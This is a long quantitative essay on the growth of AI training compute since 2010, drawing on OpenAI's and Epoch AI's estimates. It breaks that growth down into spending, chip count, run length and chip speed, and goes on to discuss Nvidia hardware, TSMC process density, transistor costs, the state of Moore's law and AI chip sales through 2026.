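Like AlphaGo Zero, Google's 2016 translation system suggested faster growth. OpenAI estimated its training compute at 79 petaflop/s-days, which also implies a doubling time of about 3.5 months. But OpenAI knew the hardware only for a research version of the system, and multiplied that version's compute by about 32 because the production version used far more data. Without the multiplier, the estimate would be about 2.5 petaflop/s-days, half as much as Xception.

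Two months after OpenAI published its analysis, Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) described the result as a comparison between two experiments and asked how long such growth could continue. Growth slowed almost immediately. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, GPT-3, the largest model in May 2020, would have used more than 500 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. According to a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov, it used only 1.5 times as much.

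In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of the dates by fitting separate lines to the years OpenAI had covered and the years that followed.

| Period | Systems | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 months |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 62 | 4.5 months |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | 93 | 5.7 months |

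For the first period, they nearly reproduced OpenAI's result with twice as many systems. Compute seems to grow more slowly over the whole span than in either period because the two trend lines don't meet. The first reaches about 10^21 FLOP at the end of 2017, while the second starts at about 5 × 10^19, twenty times lower. Someone who measured only the first period would have mistaken a temporary high for the trend.

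A few very large systems produced part of the fast growth in the first period. When Sevilla and colleagues removed the seven systems that used exceptional amounts of compute for their time, mostly Go programs from DeepMind, the doubling time for that period rose from 3.7 to 4.5 months. They concluded that either the short period or the mixing of exceptional systems with ordinary ones was enough to explain the difference between their result and OpenAI's.

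### The break around 2010

In 2019, OpenAI extended its series back to 1959 and found that training compute had doubled about every two years before 2012. It used only about ten older results and aimed to estimate the compute for each to within a factor of ten.

Sevilla and colleagues collected 121 systems from 1952 to 2022. A system had to learn from data and improve on earlier results, and it also had to be notable in some way, for example by having more than 1,000 citations or by being in use in an important product. They plotted the logarithm of each system's training compute, *C*, against its publication date and fitted straight lines:

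log₁₀ *C* = *a* + *b* × year

The slope *b* is the number of factors of ten gained per year. The lines were refitted to 1,000 random resamples of the data to find out how much the result depended on particular systems. Each time, every estimate was also multiplied by a random number between a half and two, to allow for errors in the estimates.

Before 2010 the slope was about 0.17, or a doubling every 21 months (95 percent interval: 17 to 29 months). For ordinary systems after 2010, the doubling time was 5.7 months (interval: 4 to 9 months). The earlier rate is close to Moore's law, but the later rate is much faster, and the two intervals do not overlap.

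The evidence for the earlier rate is stronger than 19 data points would usually provide, because they cover 58 years. Even if the estimates at one end were all wrong by a factor of ten, the yearly growth factor would change by only about 4 percent, and the doubling time would stay between roughly 19 and 24 months.

Training compute began growing faster around 2010, but it did not clearly jump at that point. Sevilla and colleagues found no noticeable gap between the trend lines before and after the change, and starting the second line in 2012 instead of 2010 hardly changed its slope. A modest jump could still be hidden in the data, because systems published in the same year often differed in compute by a factor of 100 or more. The move to graphics chips would have raised compute only once, so it cannot explain the sustained faster growth on its own.

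The evidence for the third era in the paper's title is weaker. Sevilla and colleagues thought that a separate group of very large models, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, used 10 to 100 times as much compute as the rest, and that the compute used by this group doubled about every 10 months. They picked out these models by looking at the graph, then chose a threshold that would select the same ones. The group had only 16 models, and they were not confident that it was a distinct category.

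### Epoch AI's 2024 update

Some of the same researchers continued the work at Epoch AI, and by May 2024 they had compute estimates for 333 notable models, more than three times as many as before. The new analysis replaced the group of very large models with a simpler one, models among the ten largest by training compute when they came out.

| Models counted | Period | Growth per year | 90 percent interval | Doubling time |
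|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 times | 3.7 to 4.6 | 5.9 months |
| Top 10 | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 times | 4.9 to 5.7 | 5.0 months |
| Top 10 | About 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 times | 3.6 to 4.9 | 5.8 months |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 times | 7.4 to 12.2 | 3.7 months |
| Top 10 language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 times | 3.1 to 7.3 | 5.2 months |

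Over 14 years, the difference between annual growth factors of 4.1 and 5.3 means that training compute for the largest models grew about 35 times as much as it did for notable models in general.

Epoch AI tried defining the frontier as the top 5 models, the top 20 and every number in between, and got similar growth rates, from 5.15 to 5.44 times a year. The estimate changes more under the rule that Sevilla and colleagues had used, which selects models far above the average for their time and gives only 3.7 times a year on the same data.

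Short periods give very imprecise estimates of growth. For notable models released after February 2022, when the earlier study ended, Epoch AI estimated growth of 4.4 times a year, with an uncertainty interval of 1.5 to 11.8. That range is consistent with both a rate close to Moore's law and the rate OpenAI reported in 2018.

### The slowdown around 2018

Growth in training compute among the top 10 models slowed between late 2016 and mid-2019. A line with a bend always fits data at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared the two using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalizes a line for each extra number needed to describe it. The bent line scored 202 and the straight line 222, where lower is better, and the bent line also did better in all 1,000 resamples. For all notable models together, the straight line did slightly better, so the evidence for a slowdown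 concerns only the largest models.

The estimated slowdown depends on whether the fit includes two Go programs released in 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. The main estimate, which excludes them, is that training compute grew 4.2 times a year after the bend. Including them lowers the estimate to 3.3 times a year, because they raise the fitted line just before it flattens. Over five years, compute would grow about 1,300-fold at the higher rate and about 390-fold at the lower rate.

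Epoch AI justified leaving these programs out by saying they were unusual. Most of their compute went into playing simulated games to generate training data, rather than into learning from existing examples. Leaving them out is reasonable for measuring how fast ordinary training runs were growing. But anyone asking how much a company was willing to spend on one system should count them, because they did use that compute.

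The slowdown looks smaller if the line may jump as well as bend. Without the Go programs, this version puts growth after 2018 at 4.8 times a year and fits nearly as well as the first. The rate after the bend could be anywhere from 3.3 to 4.8 times a year, depending on choices that reasonable people could disagree about.

Lohn, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had found the slowdown in 2023 using an earlier version of Epoch AI's data. Lohn kept only models that used at least a tenth as much compute as the previous record holder. The bent line fit better than the straight one by 32 points on the same score, where a difference of 5 to 10 counts as strong evidence. Epoch AI considers this selection rule more sensitive to outliers, since one exceptional model raises the threshold for all later ones. The bend is more credible because two different selection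 rules produced it.

Lohn's other evidence is weaker. He pointed out that about 250 days passed between OpenAI's first and second GPT models, 500 between the second and third, and 1,000 between the third and fourth. But longer gaps imply slower growth only if the increases in compute aren't correspondingly larger. GPT-4 used about 64 times as much compute as GPT-3, so compute still grew by a factor of 4.4 a year over that interval.

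Lohn also thought that companies were becoming reluctant to train larger models, because each tenfold increase in spending improved performance less than the one before. The growth rate of training compute had fallen, but it did not keep falling. Later estimates for leading language models are still about fivefold a year.

The slowdown was also much smaller than the acceleration around 2010, when the doubling time fell from about 21 months to about 6. At the frontier, the doubling time rose from a little over 4 months in the decade before mid-2020 to a little under 6 for the years since 2018. Even at the lowest estimate, 3.3 times a year, compute doubled every 7 months, more than three times as fast as Moore's law.

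Epoch AI could not determine why growth slowed, though it suggested that developers had used up their spare hardware capacity. Sevilla and colleagues had earlier suggested that the cause might be the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of making thousands of chips work together, limited budgets, or large models that companies never disclosed. Undisclosed models would make part of the slowdown an artefact of missing data.

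### Language models catch up

Training compute grew much faster for language models than for other AI systems after 2017 because language models started from a much lower level. In June 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design that nearly all later language models use. OpenAI put the training compute of the original version at 0.089 petaflop/s-days, or 7.7 × 10^18 FLOP, and Epoch AI separately calculated 7.0 × 10^18. AlphaGo Zero, released four months later, used roughly 20,000 times as much.

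GPT-3 closed the gap between language models and the largest training runs within three years of the original transformer. It used about 45,000 times as much compute as the transformer, which is growth of nearly 40 times a year. Language models could grow that fast only while developers elsewhere were already doing much larger training runs. Once GPT-3 had matched those runs, any further increase required a larger training run than anyone had done before.

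Epoch AI found that growth among the top 10 language models slowed in about June 2020, a month after GPT-3 came out, although the interval for that date runs from April 2019 to December 2021. Growth after the slowdown was 5.0 times a year, close to the rate for frontier models of all kinds. The figure of 9.5 times a year for notable language models covers both phases, so it is a poor estimate of growth after 2020.

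Estimates for individual companies are similar but less certain. Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of OpenAI's largest models grew by a factor of 5.3 a year, Google DeepMind's by 4.9 and Meta's by 7.1. Counting only OpenAI's main GPT models would raise its rate to 10.9, but that estimate is based on five models and has an interval from 4.0 to 62.6.

### Projecting from GPT-3 to GPT-4

Epoch AI checked its growth rates by starting from GPT-3, the largest model at the beginning of the decade, and projecting forward. GPT-4 came out 2.8 years later, so growth of 4 times a year implies

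3 × 10^23 × 4^2.8 ≈ 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP

which Epoch AI rounds to 1 × 10^25. It did the same for Google's Gemini Ultra.

| Model | Projected at 4 times a year | Projected at 5 times a year | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Gemini Ultra (December 2023) | 4 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |

Both estimates fall between the two projections. This test is less demanding than it looks, because Epoch AI derived the rates of 4 and 5 from data that included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. A forecaster in June 2020 would not have had those rates. Using only earlier models, Epoch AI found growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times for frontier models. Projecting these rates to December 2023 gives a range of about 2 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Gemini Ultra is within that range, but the upper end is about 15 times the lower.

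The targets are uncertain too, since neither company published its model's training compute. The check still shows that growth continued at roughly the earlier pace for several years after GPT-3. If compute had grown only as fast as Moore's law, the largest model of December 2023 would have taken about 1 × 10^24 FLOP, a fiftieth of the estimate for Gemini Ultra, and that estimate is unlikely to be so far off.

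### The rate since 2020 and its limits

In November 2026, Epoch AI still put growth at 5 times a year since 2020, now for language models that were among the top five when they came out. Its 90 percent interval is 4 to 6 times a year, which means compute doubles every 4.6 to 6 months. Over six years, the lower rate multiplies compute by about 4,000 and the higher one by about 47,000.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute has increased about 10,000-fold since 2020. Growth of 5 times a year would take 5.7 years to produce that increase, so the estimate probably covers models up to about 2025 rather than up to the date of the update.

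The sample is small. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* used the same selection rule and found growth of 4.8 times a year. It counted 42 models released since 2020, of which only 19 had a known training time. Data on utilisation are even scarcer, and a related Epoch AI study had estimates for only 22 models.

The measured growth rate also depends on the starting point. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. That is 1,600 times as much as GPT-3 took, or growth of 4.2 times a year. The rate for the top five is higher partly because GPT-3 was exceptional when it came out, with ten times as many parameters as any earlier model of its kind. Starting from such a high value lowers the measured growth rate, much as ending with one raised it in OpenAI's 2018 comparison.

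The published interval may be too narrow, because resampling the models does not detect an error that many estimates share. Suppose Epoch AI's estimates for 2020 are right, because developers published more at the time, but its recent estimates are all three times too high. Over six years, that error would inflate the yearly growth factor by a factor of 3^(1/6), or about 20 percent, and the true factor would be about 4.2 instead of 5. If companies have trained larger models without disclosing them, the published growth rate would instead be too low.

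## Why training compute outgrew chip improvement

Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while AI chips have improved much more slowly. At the recent rate of chip improvement, a developer who spent the same amount on every training run would have gained a factor of 11 in compute over six years, whereas fivefold annual growth gives a factor of more than 15,000. Developers made up most of the difference by spending more to use more chips and run them for longer.

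### How much of the growth came from spending

The compute of a training run is the money spent on it multiplied by the computation that each dollar buys, so

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

Epoch AI estimates that training costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, and the computing speed a dollar buys by a factor of 1.49. Multiplying the two implies that training compute has grown by a factor of 5.2 a year, close to the measured factor of 5.

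Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so each factor gets a share:

log 3.5 + log 1.49 = 0.544 + 0.173 = 0.717

Spending accounts for 0.544 / 0.717, or 76 percent of the growth, and price-performance for the other 24 percent.

The match between 5.2 and 5 is partly luck, because the compute figure starts in 2020 while the price-performance figure covers only 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models* found slower growth in costs over a longer period, 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 95 percent interval of 2.0 to 3.1. It counted the energy for the final training run and the part of the chips' useful life that the run used up. Combining that rate with price-performance growth of 1.35 times a year, which Epoch AI has used elsewhere, gives compute growth of only 3.2 times a year. That is too low, but spending again accounts for about three quarters of the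 growth, so this share seems more reliable than the individual rates.

The cost of the most expensive training run has also grown more slowly than 3.5 times a year. Poleg finds in *The price of the frontier* that it rose roughly tenfold from GPT-4 in 2023 to July 2026, or about 2 times a year. At 3.5 times a year, it would have risen about 65-fold. GPT-4 was unusually expensive for its time, which lowers the measured growth, and companies may since have trained more expensive models without publishing enough to estimate their cost.

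Hardware made up 47 to 67 percent of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, according to Epoch AI. Research staff made up 29 to 49 percent, and energy only 2 to 6 percent.

### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

Epoch AI instead broke down the growth by hardware, for models from 2018 onward that were among the ten largest by training compute at release.

| | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of the growth |
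|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 1.50 to 1.91 | about 40 percent |
| Length of the run | 1.53 times | 1.37 to 1.71 | about 33 percent |
| Speed per chip | 1.41 times | 1.36 to 1.48 | about 27 percent |

Multiplying the three rates gives growth of 3.6 times a year, less than the 4.2 times a year that Epoch AI measured directly. The figures differ because developers don't disclose all three numbers for every model. For models where Epoch AI had all three, their product grew 4.3 times a year. Utilisation grew only about 1.1 times a year.

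In the calculation by hardware, faster chips account for about a quarter of the growth, close to the share that price-performance accounts for in the calculation by money. This agreement means less than it might seem to, because the two calculations treat a faster but more expensive chip differently. After inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, but is roughly 200 times as fast. The calculation by hardware counts the full factor of 200 as chip improvement, while the calculation by money counts only about 37, the gain in performance per dollar that Epoch AI reports.

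The shares also depend somewhat on which models are included. Among the five largest models at any time, instead of the ten largest, the increase in the number of chips accounts for 48 percent of the growth in training compute. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the growth in chip speed from a factor of 1.4 a year to 1.6.

Epoch AI estimates that training runs for language models have grown 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 1.3 to 1.5. At that rate, a two-week run grows to 15 weeks in six years. Longer runs would then account for about a fifth of the fivefold annual growth in training compute, and developers would have needed 3.6 times as much sustained computing speed each year. Longer runs are the only source of growth that needs no additional chips, but developers can't keep extending them, because a run that starts later can use better hardware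 and methods.

### The growth of AI supercomputers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 AI supercomputers, the machines on which companies train their models, from 2019 to early 2025. It measures trends for the 57 that were among the world's ten fastest when they started operating.

| | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Speed on 16-bit numbers | 2.5 times |
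| Number of chips | 1.6 times |
| Speed per chip | 1.6 times |
| Hardware cost, after inflation | 1.9 times |
| Power needed | 2.0 times |
| Speed per watt | 1.34 times |

In January 2019 the fastest AI supercomputer was Summit, at a US government laboratory. It had 27,648 chips, needed 13 megawatts and cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars. By March 2025 the fastest was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts. Its hardware cost an estimated $7 billion.

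Dividing the growth in speed by the growth in cost gives about 1.3 times as much speed per dollar each year. Rising budgets mattered more, as they did for training runs. By contrast, budgets for traditional scientific supercomputers came mostly from governments and rose slowly. The speed of the fastest one on 64-bit numbers grew by a factor of 1.45 a year from 1994 to 2023, close to Moore's law.

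Supercomputer speed grew 2.5-fold a year while training compute grew 4- to 5-fold, but the two trends are compatible. The 2.5-fold figure includes government machines and counts only 16-bit speed. Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of company machines, measured in each chip's fastest number format, grew 3.0-fold a year. Training runs also became 1.4 times longer each year, which raises the annual growth in compute to 4.2-fold. Companies also had room to use a larger share of their machines, because throughout the period the largest company supercomputers were about ten times as fast as the largest known training runs required.

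The study covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and its cost estimates could be off by a factor of three. Comparing only the leading machines also gives slower growth, about 1.9 times a year rather than 2.5. Colossus was 57 times as fast as Summit, but Summit was already far ahead of most other machines in 2019.

### What a dollar buys

Price-performance has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, which seems slightly faster than the two-year doubling of Moore's law. Epoch AI gives a range of 1.4 to 2.3 years, though, so it may not have been faster. Most of the gain came with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as price-performance had risen only 6 percent a year until mid-2024.

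| Chip and time of purchase | Performance per dollar, where an H100 in late 2025 = 1 |
|---|---|
| A100, early 2023 | 0.63 |
| H100, early 2023 | 0.80 |
| H100, late 2025 | 1.00 |
| GB200 (Blackwell), late 2025 | 1.76 |
| GB300 (Blackwell), late 2025 | 2.33 |

Chips can get much faster without giving buyers much more performance per dollar. An H100 is more than three times as fast as an A100, but in 2023 it offered only about a quarter more performance per dollar because it cost much more. The H100's performance per dollar later rose by 25 percent without any change to the chip, because its price fell from $30,000 to $26,000 and inflation lowered the real price further.

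Profit margins distort the comparison too. Google's TPU v6e scores 5.88, but Epoch AI bases that figure on what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas the Nvidia prices include Nvidia's margin. An outside buyer would probably pay Google much more.

Epoch AI's measure multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An 8-bit operation therefore counts half as much as a 16-bit one, and a chip does not score higher merely because it uses shorter numbers. A developer who can train with shorter numbers gains more than 49 percent a year.

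### From the A100 to the B200

Three Nvidia chips show how much of the gain in speed came from having more transistors. The table gives their peak speeds from Epoch AI, in trillions of operations per second.

| | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
| Large pieces of silicon | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Transistors | 54 billion | 80 billion | 208 billion |
| 32-bit numbers, ordinary circuits | 19 | 67 | 62 |
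| 16-bit numbers, matrix circuits | 310 | 990 | 2,200 |
| 8-bit numbers, matrix circuits | 620 | 2,000 | 4,500 |

From the A100 to the B200, the number of transistors grew nearly fourfold and speed on 16-bit numbers grew about sevenfold. Speed on 32-bit numbers grew only threefold, and it fell slightly from the H100 to the B200, because Nvidia used the extra transistors for other things.

The B200 is two large pieces of silicon that work as one chip. Each piece is only about 11 percent faster than an H100 on 16-bit numbers, so most of the gain from the H100 to the B200 came from using twice as much silicon. Without its matrix circuits and shorter numbers, the B200 would be slower than the H100.

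Matrix circuits, which Nvidia calls tensor cores, save energy by doing more work per instruction. Dally (2026), Nvidia's chief scientist, explained the saving in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* with figures for an older manufacturing process. Fetching and decoding an instruction takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while one multiplication and one addition together take only 1.5, so about 95 percent of the energy goes to overhead. A matrix instruction has the same overhead but does 64 multiplications and 64 additions, which take another 110 picojoules. The total energy per operation falls from about 16 picojoules to 1.1.

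Dally has twice broken down Nvidia's gains since 2012 by source. The earlier breakdown is in the slides for Dally (2023), *Hardware for Deep Learning*.

| Source of the gain in speed per chip | 2012 to 2022 | 2012 to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16 times | 32 times |
| Instructions that do more work | 12.5 times | about 13 times |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5 times | 3 times |
| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2 times | 2 times |
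| Two pieces of silicon | none | 2 times |
| Total | 1,000 times | about 5,000 times |

The thousandfold gain in ten years is sometimes called Huang's law, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Nvidia's *Heeding Huang's Law* contrasts it with the previous generation of engineering, which relied on making transistors smaller and faster.

Dally's factor of 3 probably understates the contribution of smaller transistors, which he measured by performance per watt. The 2012 chip in his comparison had about 7 billion transistors, while each half of a Blackwell chip has 104 billion, nearly 15 times as many. Designers could not have fitted today's matrix circuits on the older chip. The gains he attributes to design also depended on having more transistors, so no split between the two is entirely right. Dally also works for a company that sells chip designs and pays others to manufacture them.

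### Shorter numbers

A computer stores a decimal number as a sign, an exponent that sets its size, and digits that set its precision. A common 16-bit format uses 1 bit for the sign, 5 for the exponent and 10 for the digits. Shorter formats save memory, and they save even more on multiplication, because the circuit has to combine every digit of one number with every digit of the other. Halving the length cuts this work to about a quarter. In Dally's figures, a 32-bit multiplier takes up 7,700 square micrometres and a 16-bit one 1,640, so nearly five of the smaller ones fit in the same space.

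Neural networks tolerate the loss of precision because each output is a sum of thousands of products, and small rounding errors tend to cancel out. But 4 bits can represent only 16 values, too few to represent both weights near 1 and weights near 0.001 well. Nvidia therefore divides the numbers into small groups and stores a separate multiplier for each group. If 16 numbers share one 8-bit multiplier, they take an average of 4.5 bits each.

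Developers take several years to adopt a new number format for training. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) identified the format used for 272 notable models. Most training used 32-bit numbers until the late 2010s. Two 16-bit formats each reached half of new models in about three years and became the default within five. On the same schedule, 8-bit training would become standard in about 2028. The largest developers may switch sooner because they tend to adopt new formats early, though they also disclose the least about them. Training with 4-bit numbers is still hard to keep stable.

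The gains in practice are also smaller than the peak speeds suggest. The cloud company Runpod describes a test in which the developers of a software library trained an 8-billion-parameter model on eight chips. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubled the peak speed of the matrix circuits but made training only about 25 percent faster. By Amdahl's law, that is what one would expect if the faster circuits handled only 40 percent of the original running time:

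1 / (0.6 + 0.4/2) = 1.25

The remaining time went to steps such as moving data between chips, which shorter numbers sped up less or not at all. Larger models spend more of their time on matrix multiplication, so they might gain more, but this test doesn't show how much.

Peak speeds can also mislead. Epoch AI's table lists the H100 as about 30 times as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 32-bit numbers, but the accompanying text gives 59 times. The higher figure apparently applies when half the weights are zero, which lets the chip skip them.

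In a 2026 talk, Dally credited too much of the growth in training compute to faster chips. He said that the compute needed for a leading model grew 10 million times from AlexNet to about 2024, with a factor of 5,000 coming from faster chips and a factor of 2,000 from using many at once. But the 5,000 is for a Blackwell chip working on 4-bit numbers and skipping zeros, which is not how developers trained the models of 2024. An H100 working on 16-bit numbers is about 630 times as fast as one of AlexNet's graphics cards. If chips improved by that much, more chips and longer runs must account for the remaining factor of about 16,000.

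### Larger packages and faster memory

The B200 combines two pieces of silicon in one package to get around a manufacturing limit on chip size. The machine that prints a chip's pattern with light can expose only a limited area at a time, called the reticle limit. Manufacturers get past this limit by mounting several pieces of silicon side by side and connecting them closely enough to work as one chip.

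TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, currently produces packages with an area of 5.5 reticles. It plans to produce 14-reticle packages in 2028, with room for about ten large processors and 20 stacks of memory (TSMC, 2026). That would be 2.5 times the area in about two years. Moore's law predicts only a doubling of transistors in that time, so larger packages alone could keep the number of transistors per package on pace even if transistors stopped shrinking. However, the additional silicon costs money and needs power and cooling.

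Matrix circuits are idle until data arrives, so AI chips need fast access to memory. High-bandwidth memory provides this by stacking several memory chips right next to the processor. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that this memory and advanced packaging limited the production of AI chips in 2025, while the supply of processors did not. So a company that made twice as many transistors that year could not have sold many more AI chips.

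### Transistor density in 2026

Manufacturers still make transistors smaller, but each step now shrinks them only modestly. They name each manufacturing process after a length, such as 2 nanometres, that no longer matches the size of any part. TSMC's 2-nanometre process, N2, entered volume production in the last quarter of 2025, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Unleashing the intelligence revolution*. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) lists the processes TSMC plans to introduce next.

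| Process | Volume production | Increase in density |
|---|---|---|
| A16 | 2027 | 7 to 10 percent over N2P, a version of N2 |
| A14 | 2028 | 20 percent over N2 |
| A13 | 2029 | about 6 percent over A14 |

From TSMC's N2 process to its A13, density rises by a factor of 1.2 × 1.06, or 1.27, in about three and a half years. At that rate, density would take about ten years to double. TSMC has also announced an A12 process for AI chips in 2029 but has not said how dense it will be, so the best process that year may be denser than A13.

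One reason for the small gains is that different parts of a chip shrink at different rates. On-chip memory (SRAM) had almost stopped shrinking by the early 2020s. TSMC's standard memory cell took up 0.021 square micrometres in both its 5-nanometre process and the most widely used version of its 3-nanometre process. TSMC calculates density for a typical chip that is 50 percent logic, 30 percent on-chip memory and 20 percent analog circuits. If the logic became twice as dense and the other parts stayed the same size, the chip would still need 75 percent of its former area (25 percent for logic, 30 for memory and 20 for analog circuits), and overall density would rise by only a third.

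The stall in memory and analog density may be ending. TSMC expects logic to become 23 percent denser from its N2 process to its A14 process, and the whole chip 20 percent denser, which would require the memory and analog parts together to become about 17 percent denser.

### Cost per transistor

Since Moore's 1965 article, the trend has changed most in the cost of a transistor. In *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, the analyst Bajarin (2026) estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 to manufacture in TSMC's 5-nanometre process and will cost about $11 in its A16 process. Bajarin finds that the cost had already been nearly flat for several generations. More expensive factories are one cause. Capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion for the 5-nanometre process and costs $28 billion to $30 billion for N2 and A16.

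These estimates rely on wafer prices that TSMC does not publish. Sims's *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%* and HWCooling's *TSMC’s 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* both cite Taiwanese press reports that an N2 wafer costs $30,000. HWCooling puts a 3-nanometre wafer at $18,000 to $20,000. PhoneArena cites a later report of $22,000 to $24,000 for N2, an increase of 10 to 20 percent.

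Whether transistors became more expensive depends on which report is right. N2 is about 15 percent denser than the 3-nanometre process. If the wafer costs 50 percent more, each transistor costs about 30 percent more (1.5 / 1.15). If it costs 10 to 20 percent more, the cost per transistor changes by at most about 4 percent either way. Neither report supports the steady decline that Moore described. Bajarin is likewise more confident in the upward direction than in the exact figures.

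Rising costs have also reduced competition. The consultancy Simon-Kucher counts a dozen manufacturers of the most advanced chips in 2000, six in 2010 and three in 2026. The newest machines for printing chip patterns cost around $380 million each, up from about $220 million for the current generation. TSMC plans to do without the newest machines through at least 2029.

Higher manufacturing costs have had little effect on AI developers so far. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so at $5.40 per billion, its processor costs about $430 to manufacture. That is less than 2 percent of the $26,000 that buyers paid for the chip in 2025. Memory, packaging and Nvidia's profit margin account for much more of the price, which would barely need to rise even if the cost per transistor doubled. A maker of cheap phones would find the same increase much harder to absorb.

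### Whether Moore's law has ended

Dally calls Moore's law "largely dead" because newer manufacturing processes contribute so little to the speed of Nvidia's chips. TechInsights' *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* argues more narrowly that manufacturers can no longer rely on smaller transistors to lower costs, but still use them to make more valuable chips. Kevin Zhang, a senior executive at TSMC, told Tom's Hardware that the company's engineers "continue to find a way to drive the technology scaling". Zhang and Dally both have a commercial interest in their opposing views.

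They disagree less about the facts than about which quantity should count.

| Quantity | Recent trend |
|---|---|
| Transistors per package, A100 to B200 | Doubling about every 2 years |
| Transistors per piece of silicon, A100 to B200 | Doubling about every 4 years |
| Transistor density, N2 to A13 | Doubling about every 10 years |
| Manufacturing cost per transistor | Flat or rising |
| AI chip speed per dollar | Doubling about every 1.7 years |

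By the popular definition of Moore's law, which counts the transistors on a leading chip, the law still held for Nvidia's products up to 2024 if a whole package counts as one chip. Some of that growth came from using more silicon, since two pieces hold twice as many transistors as one. Moore also included this kind of growth in 1975, when he attributed a factor of 20 in the growth up to then to larger chips.

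The problem with this defence is that larger chips in Moore's time came with a falling cost per transistor. Today a manufacturer that doubles the silicon in a package roughly doubles the silicon's cost. Moore's original claim, that progress makes each component cheaper, no longer holds at the leading edge. AI developers have been able to keep buying more transistors mainly because their budgets have grown faster than the cost.

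## 2023 to 2026: chip sales, company capacity and training runs grow at different rates

Bigger budgets have increased computing power since 2023, but the growth rate depends on whose computing power is counted and what it is used for. The total computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year, while OpenAI's capacity grew by a factor of about 4 a year. A company's capacity can grow faster than chip sales if it gets a larger share of the chips. Its largest training run can grow faster still if the company uses a larger share of its capacity for that run.

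| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Trend | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of chips sold per quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5 times | Slowed from 6 times in 2023 | Good |
| OpenAI's total capacity | End of 2023 to end of 2025 | About 4 times | Held for two years | Fair |
| Largest data centre | Since August 2024 | 3.3 times | Held | Fair |
| Largest training runs | Since 2020 | 5 times | Unclear since early 2025 | Weak for recent models |
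| Capacity for running AI agents | One year to mid-2026 | 4.6 times | Too short to tell | Weak |

### Chip sales

AI chip sales surged in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 and Nvidia began selling the H100. Epoch AI's estimates of quarterly sales for each chip type add up to a capacity of about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 and 534,000 a year later, or 5.9 times as much. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the capacity sold has since grown about 2.5-fold a year on average.

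In January 2026 Epoch AI had published a higher rate, 3.3 times a year since 2022, or a doubling every seven months. It described this as growth in total available capacity, but as Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, explains, it fitted the trend to quarterly sales. The two results are compatible because the January figure includes the surge. One year of growth at 6 times and two years at 2.5 times give

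6 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 37.5

and the cube root of 37.5 is 3.35. The change from seven months to nine therefore doesn't mean that sales slowed during 2026. Most of it comes from leaving out 2023.

The January figure may also be a little too high. Epoch AI has data on Nvidia from 2022 and on Google from 2023, but on other chip designers only from 2024. Amazon, AMD and Huawei account for a quarter of total sales in the first three months they are included. Total sales therefore appear to jump 73 percent in three months, although the combined sales of Nvidia and Google rose only 30 percent. If the fit does not correct for this, it overstates the yearly growth factor by roughly a tenth.

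Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find the change statistically significant. Any slowdown could be a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia has started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no revenue from it by the end of July 2026. By contrast, Broadcom, which produces Google's chips, doubled its shipments between its second and third fiscal quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. That is more than all the companies in the series sold in 2022 and 2023 combined.

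The slowdown from 6 to 2.5 times a year is well supported. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses company accounts and disclosures, analysts' reports and news coverage. Its estimate of Nvidia's H100 and H200 sales in the last quarter of 2023 is 422,000 chips, with a 90 percent range of 356,000 to 501,000. An error of that size is too small to explain the difference between growth of 6 times and 2.5 times a year. The estimates for Huawei and for Amazon's older chips are much rougher, but those chips made up less than a tenth of capacity sold in early 2024.

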